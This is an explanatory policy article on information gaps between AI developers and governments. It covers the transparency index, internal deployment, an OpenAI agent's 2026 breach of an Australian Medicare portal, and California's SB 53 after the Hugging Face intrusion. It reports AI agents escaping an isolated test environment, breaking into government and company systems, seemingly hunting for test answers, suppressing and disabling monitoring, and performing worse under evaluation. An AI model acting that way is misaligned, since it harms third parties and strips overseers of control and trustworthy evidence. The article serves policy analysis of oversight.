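# Information asymmetries between general-purpose AI developers and governments

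## What AI developers know that governments do not

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and research. The companies that train these models, known as developers (EU law says "providers"), learn what went into the training data, how a model did on the company's own tests, what went wrong and whether the staff managed to fix it. Governments often have to decide without those facts whether to restrict the models, buy them or warn people about them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other lacks. For example, the Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

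Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to back an international review of the science of advanced AI. Both full editions of the review discuss the information gap between AI developers and governments, the first only briefly. Bengio (2025) wrote that edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as chair of a group of 96 experts. Section 3.2.2 notes that much of the most advanced work and expertise is inside private companies, so policymakers and the public can struggle to get the technical knowledge they need. A passage just before this, on legal liability, notes that AI companies often treat their training data, methods and operating procedures as commercially sensitive. This limits institutional transparency, which is how far a company opens its technical and organisational information to public or government scrutiny. The passage is mostly about courts,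 which cannot easily trace a harm to a responsible person when they cannot see what the company did.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made information asymmetries one of four categories of challenge, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They were also more specific about what developers know. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and they never disclose much of this. Outsiders cannot check by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

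### What disclosure can cure

Developers, like governments, cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do or explain why it gave one answer and not another. A model gains its abilities when an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the output matches the training data, so nobody designs those abilities piece by piece. Bengio thought the resulting state of knowledge was closer to what people know about growing brains or cells than to what engineers know about aeroplanes. Computer scientists cannot currently guarantee that a given system will never do a given thing, so a law ordering developers to provide such a guarantee would achieve nothing or do harm. Disclosure can give governments what developers know, but learning what neither knows requires research.

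Developers have private internal test results that they can share with governments, but these scores can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks (standard tests) fail to measure the skill they claim to measure, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Sharing the results does not remove these flaws, but it still leaves regulators better informed, especially if developers also share their own doubts about the tests.

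The facts that developers do hold are also more valuable because neither they nor governments fully understand how the models work. If nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its inner structure, the best remaining evidence comes from observing odd test results, near misses and failures in use, and developers collect most of this evidence.

These information asymmetries contribute to what Bengio called the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on weak evidence risk adopting useless or unnecessary measures, while those who wait for better evidence may act too late. The 2025 account attributed the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues named two causes, gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries. The distinction matters for policy because legislation cannot speed up scientific discovery, but companies may already hold some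 of the evidence that legislators are waiting for.

Training data is a good example. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. A government considering whether to require such filtering would want to know which developers already do it, what they remove, and what happened to their models afterwards. Without these facts, the government has to guess or commission its own research. Meanwhile, the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years.

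### Why developers stay silent

Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but add that nondisclosure can also hide questionable conduct, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that copyright suits give developers a clear motive to say little about their data. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these motives explains a developer's secrecy.

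Protecting security and trade secrets is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it mostly justifies withholding information from the public and is a much weaker reason for withholding it from governments. If a company published a description of how it monitors for misuse, the description would help attackers. If the company instead sent it to a regulator over a secure channel, it would help attackers only if the regulator leaked it. Much the same applies to trade secrets. A company that fears enforcement, however, has a reason to withhold information from the regulator in particular.

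Economists have an argument that these information gaps should not matter much, because firms will disclose what they know without a law requiring it. Two of its standard sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose the safety of a model is a number between 0 and 100, with developers spread evenly along the scale. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it for free, and customers pay more for safer models. If no developer discloses, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 does better by proving its number. The average among the rest is then 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. After *n* rounds, only developers below 100/2ⁿ are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect that any information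 a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

Almost every condition of the argument fails for general-purpose AI. For one thing, disclosure can hurt the developer. Opening up the training data may invite a lawsuit or help a rival, so a developer may stay silent even when its news is good. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theory paper, covers equilibria in which only some firms disclose and the market still pays a positive price for the silent ones. It proves that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the full-disclosure equilibrium fails a standard test called neologism-proofness (roughly, some firms could upset it with an unexpected statement that listeners would have reason to believe).

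Customers must also know that the seller has the information. Nobody outside a developer knows every test its staff have run, so outsiders cannot tell a company withholding an alarming result from one that never ran the test. The textbook model also assumes that sellers can withhold information but cannot mislead. However, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks. Customers can mistake this selective disclosure for full disclosure.

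For governments, the model's most important failure is probably in its last step, where buyers who suspect the worst punish silence by paying less. Many of the harms from AI fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so buyers have limited reason to do so, and governments do not set the price at all. An official may correctly read a developer's silence as bad news and still have no legal ground to act unless a law makes silence an offence. *When Life Gives You AI* reports a similar problem in consumer goods: when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of better products disclose and makers of worse ones often do not, while compulsory labels shift demand and leave consumers better off.

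### How much developers publish

If unravelling worked, the major developers would have published most of what they know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic check on whether they have. ("Foundation model" is close in meaning to "general-purpose AI model".) For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 its use and effects after release. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores.

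Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the Index. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36. The gaps in disclosure were concentrated in particular areas, as the International AI Safety Report would suggest. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three at most. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers cannot know whether a good score reflects skill or memorization.

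| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the Index team for six | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method and participation make the trend hard to interpret. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies put new information into reports that they wrote for the Index, which they could not do before. The 2025 edition then introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only 9 unchanged, and several were deliberately made stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an online summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Some of the 17-point fall is certainly real, though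 these numbers don't show how much. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The level of the scores is harder to explain away than the trend. IBM met all 34 indicators that Midjourney and Mistral both failed to meet, so a company can disclose this information and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and that present conditions neither force disclosure nor prevent it. This is close to direct evidence that unravelling is not happening.

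The Index measures only public disclosure, so a company could answer every question from a regulator in confidence and still score zero. Most of the reports date from May and June 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect that August and before California enacted its transparency law, SB 53, in September.

### Models inside the company

The Index scores each company on one released flagship model. Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before release and sometimes with no plan to release them. The information asymmetry is greatest for this internal deployment. Outsiders can learn about a released model without its developer's cooperation, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart. None of this happens when only employees use a model. Such a model may also be riskier than a released one. Kwon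 and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in regulating internal models. Officials normally establish that a law covers an activity before they demand information, assess compliance and enforce the law. To establish that a law covers an internal model, they need to know how much compute went into it, what it can do, what the company uses it for and whether it is in operation at all. But they have no power to demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

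The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developers it covers. But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill's participation requirement, and nobody outside it would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

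New York's RAISE Act gives officials a list of large frontier developers, but not of the models those developers run. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. SB 53 has no such register, and the EU's Code of Practice ties its most detailed reports to placing a model on the market. Regulators already know that the biggest companies, such as OpenAI, exist. It is harder for them to learn when one of these companies has started using a new system, and what that system can do.

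Governments get more information from other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have on-site inspectors with access to live monitoring data. Drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins and results as trials proceed, so regulators see evidence about a drug before it reaches the market.

If governments gained the power to require disclosure, they could draw on the list in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026), which has four categories. On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, how they score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of internal computing they use. On usage, it would report what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human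 expert reviews. On safety mitigations, it would describe its monitoring systems and whether anyone has tried to defeat them. On governance, it would report which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company revises its rules. A new report would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changed significantly. The list also covers publicly available models if the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as AI research. Kwon and Casper count only models exclusive to the company, so their definition would stop covering a model once it was released, even if the company continued to use it internally in the same way.

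A valid objection to publishing all this is that if a developer announced that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues accept the point and propose that developers publish only rounded or high-level figures, and give the details in confidence to regulators or to outside evaluators bound by non-disclosure agreements. This seems about right as an answer to the gap between companies and governments, since a government can learn a fact without the whole industry learning it. However, independent researchers lose the chance to spot errors, and the regulator has to do the checking alone.

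A developer could understate what its internal models do, and someone without access to them would struggle to notice. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because SB 53 makes developers publish their safety frameworks, which leaves a written record that could embarrass them later. But that depends on somebody finding out the truth, which internal deployment makes unlikely. Direct access for outside evaluators looks more promising. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. SB 53 does not directly require any outside evaluation of this kind.

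## How Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) got into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had not released the model and was running it internally without the safeguards of its public products. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date.

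### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, and Australia's security agencies did not notice. (Most press reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

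OpenAI found the breach only because another one in July led it to review the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. In the July breach, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident internally.

At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and they opened the email at 2.12 pm on Friday. After the weekend they began testing for the weakness it described, and on Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it was real. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, although the Institute was an obvious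 recipient for a report about a misbehaving AI agent.

OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At the time, Albanese assumed that somebody had a commercial reason for asking about spending on medicines, but OpenAI says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation.

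### What the agent reached

OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The government agreed that the agent had accessed no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the material "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public.

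OpenAI told Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", whereas Albanese told the public that a company's agent had gained unauthorised access. Both descriptions are accurate, but security teams handle vulnerability reports routinely, which probably helps explain why staff spent their first days checking the server and did not call OpenAI.

OpenAI's own accounts also seem to conflict. In its email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had taken login credentials. On 28 September it published a longer account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Citing that account, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent did take credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in the weeks between, or the news report may be loosely worded.

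Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. A review of archived copies of the website suggested that the portal had directed visitors to the data without asking them to log in (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). The email, which ministers released a few days later, counts against this reading, because an agent that only followed the site's directions would not have needed to create files on the server. The agent's activity logs could settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

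### Where the time went

From the breach to the Prime Minister's office took 92 days, which divide as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew of the breach | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Nobody | OpenAI had not reviewed its records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI | OpenAI had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at Services Australia | The warning moved slowly through government |

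The 54 is a maximum and the 29 a minimum because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident *by* 12 August. If it did so a week earlier, the figures become 47 and 36. Either way they add up to 83 days between the breach and the email. (Press reports that start from the American date get 84.)

Only the 29 days are an information asymmetry in the strict sense, because until August neither OpenAI nor Australia knew of the breach. OpenAI was slightly better placed to discover it, since it had the agent's records all along, but Australia could have examined its own server. Albanese has said that an inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion.

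The government caused most of the nine-day delay after the email, but OpenAI contributed by sending it to a public inbox. The email went unread for about a day and a half. Services Australia then took four days to confirm the weakness, and the news took about four more to reach the Prime Minister's office. A phone call to a senior official would probably have shortened all of these delays.

Services Australia's testers could still confirm the weakness on 15 September, so it had stayed open for the 29 days when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

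### OpenAI's reasons and Australia's response

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This does not explain why it could not send a short warning first, though it is reasonable to want to get the facts straight before alarming a government. The email it eventually sent was not very detailed, at five paragraphs. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the matter. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then.

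Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely conceded both points at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

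In its September account, OpenAI named three bodies whose sites were involved in addition to the Medicare portal: the Victorian Department of Health, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the three. It told the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the Institute on 24 September, about six weeks after it found the activity. By 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

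Probably no law required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which suggests that Australia does not already require it. In early September, before the Medicare case was public, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, although the EU's AI Act might. Australia is investigating the breach itself as a possible offence. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that a government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime and will review AI-related cyber incidents more broadly.

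The government also ordered a rapid review by its agencies, closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to monitor models more closely during training. It is also setting up its own taskforce of external Australian experts, who are due before the end of 2026 to propose better rules for reporting such incidents.

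If the 2027 legislation only sets a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, it will address the 29 days between discovery and notification but not the 54 days before discovery. Even if OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on 12 August, the agency would have heard nearly eight weeks after the breach. Such a deadline could also discourage developers from searching their records, because they would have to report only what they found. A duty to review agent activity within a fixed time would deal with this, though it would be expensive for the developer and hard for a regulator to enforce. The nine days look much easier to fix, with a staffed contact point that developers know about and a rule about whom its staff must call.

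### What outsiders could see

Australia depended on OpenAI to volunteer what it had found. In mid-September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). No US law required these disclosures, but OpenAI decides what counts as a case and when to publish it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the more durable solution is to extend the transparency laws to cover such incidents at any company.

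Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found some of the activity without OpenAI's help. Their paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), uses public records from urlquery.net, a web security service that visits pages submitted by anyone and can publish what it finds. Agents that could not reach a page directly had been submitting its address to the service instead, so their requests appeared in a public log. The researchers collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

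The agents were mostly looking for ordinary statistics. Three times in May and June, when normal retrieval failed, they tried to break into the site that held the data. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three, including the Australian one, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. These outside researchers, working from public records, reported their findings at about the same time as OpenAI warned the Institute. Their report is dated 23 September and OpenAI's notification came on the 24th, but the two may be only hours apart because of the time difference.

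In the scans, Transluce also found activity earlier than the cases then public, which went back to May. On 6 March, an agent was working around access limits to find Thai drug-enforcement statistics. There are weaker signs of activity from November 2025, though the researchers are less confident that the same agents were responsible. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' testing back to that month.

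Other outsiders have found more activity by AI agents. Citing six sets of independent investigators, Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites. A week after the Australian announcement, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added evidence from a Portuguese web archive of failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada, and of aggressive probing of many other US government sites. They found no case in which agents obtained anything that was not already public.

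This method depends on luck, because it works only when agents happen to use a service that keeps public records. Urlquery.net also allows private scans, which the researchers could not see. The Medicare portal is not among the three targets that Transluce identified. The evidence of that breach was in OpenAI's records and on the government's server.

### Why 19 cases do not give a rate

The 19 published cases can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the count also depends on how many cases OpenAI detects and publishes. The number of cases a developer publishes is *N* × *r* × *d* × *p*, where *N* is the number of runs its agents complete, *r* is the share of runs in which they misbehave, *d* is the share of those cases the developer detects, and *p* is the share of detected cases it publishes. For OpenAI the product is 19. Outsiders know that *N* is in the billions, but they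 know almost nothing about *r*, *d* or *p*. If OpenAI detects a fifth of cases and publishes half of those, there were 190 cases in total. If it detects one in a hundred and still publishes half, there were 3,800.

There is good reason to think *d* is well below one. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI has also said that going through its logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties. It warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The cluster of cases in May and June may partly reflect where OpenAI looked first. A rise in the count next year could mean worse behaviour, better detection or more candour, and readers could not tell which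 from the total alone. Cases are also not a consistent unit, since one can involve a single agent or several hundred.

The 19 published cases cannot give a rate, because that would require a known number of runs and someone checking all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, came close to meeting those conditions in July, when it tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That is a rate, but it does not carry over to ordinary use, because the Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards.

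The same difficulty applies when a company reports no cases. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and that it would have notified the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner". He may well be right, but the inquiry had only the company's own review to go on. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that when Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for incidents in which its models had reached real systems, its first scan missed one of the four.

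## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California, where OpenAI is based, already had a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, but state officials said the break-in did not qualify.

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked three experts to help the state find a workable approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the conclusions of the working group they led. Under the group's approach, which it called "trust but verify", the state would draw on the companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their models. Outsiders could check the companies' claims through means that included third-party evaluation,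 whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release. The group endorsed no particular bill, but the legislature cited its principles in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in 2026.

### What developers must disclose

The full text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets thresholds for computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

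Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
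- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They choose their own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous. They can also legally change the framework at any time, even to weaken its commitments, provided that they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

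When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

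Developers need not publish a transparency report for a model that only their employees use, because the duty begins when they make a model available to others. For internal deployment, large developers must send Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk. These are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The summaries give the state some information about models that the public cannot see. But each developer summarizes its own assessment, and nothing in the statute lets Cal OES demand the full assessment, test the model or visit the company.

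SB 53 also gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and generally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

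The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

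### Reporting a critical safety incident

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than Cal OES. The report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES only has to review those from developers.

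The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Few companies train frontier models, so almost any informative description of an incident might identify the developer, and the annual reports could contain very little detail.

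Cal OES may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. The federal rule need not require developers to report to California, so the state could receive less information.

### Why the intrusion did not count

While OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models, its agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 700 agents took part and that no human directed the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports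 that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The state said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The analysis below compares the statute with the published facts, though officials may have reasoned differently.

| Critical safety incident | Harm or risk required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
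|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them | Death or bodily injury | No reported access to such weights and no reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The conduct fits, but the harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
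| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The intrusion falls outside the loss-of-control clause only because it injured no one. If it had caused one person to break a wrist, OpenAI would have had to report it. But an agent that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would fall outside both the loss-of-control clause and the catastrophic-risk clause.

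Applying the catastrophic-risk clause to the intrusion seems to me a strained reading of the statute. The clause requires only "harm" from a risk that has materialised and does not repeat the figures, so one could argue that a little harm might be enough once a dangerous kind of event has begun. But the figures are part of what makes a risk catastrophic, and a risk of mass death has not materialised when agents read five datasets.

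The deception clause is the hardest to dismiss because it requires no injury. The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. But the clause applies only if the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and getting around a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute does not define how large an increase is material. The developer is the first to judge this for its own model, and it reports nothing if it decides that the increase was too small.

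A later case fits the clause better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This happened in ordinary internal use, so the exception for tests would not apply, but the question of catastrophic risk would remain. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition as of 30 November. They also describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

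### What the Attorney General found out

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Critics said the changes would burden its rivals. The criticism has some logic, because incident reporting applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, and a large company can handle the work more easily. But the state may need the reports whatever OpenAI's motives are.

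Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and made the subpoena public the next day. Under a reporting duty, the developer's staff decide whether an event meets the legal definition and report it only if they think it does. With a subpoena, the Attorney General chooses the questions, and the company must answer them or challenge the demand in court, whether or not the events were critical safety incidents.

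Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. This is a first rough estimate of a share that outsiders could not work out from OpenAI's publications. It may be off if investigators and OpenAI counted incidents differently, and it does not cover incidents that OpenAI failed to detect.

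The information came late. OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, so it must have discovered it by then, and a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired by 5 August. Bonta served the subpoena 56 days after that, and the figure of 80 became public with the lawsuit, 103 days after it. An investigator also needs a reason to start asking. Bonta had one because the intrusion was already public, but a subpoena is little use when nobody outside the company has heard of the incident.

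Bonta brought the case under two general laws: California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from them, and penalties from each of the two defendants of $2,500 per violation of the competition law. He argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that the full extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the intrusion. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

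### Is SB 53 a good first step?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted much of this a year earlier. The group objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower one.

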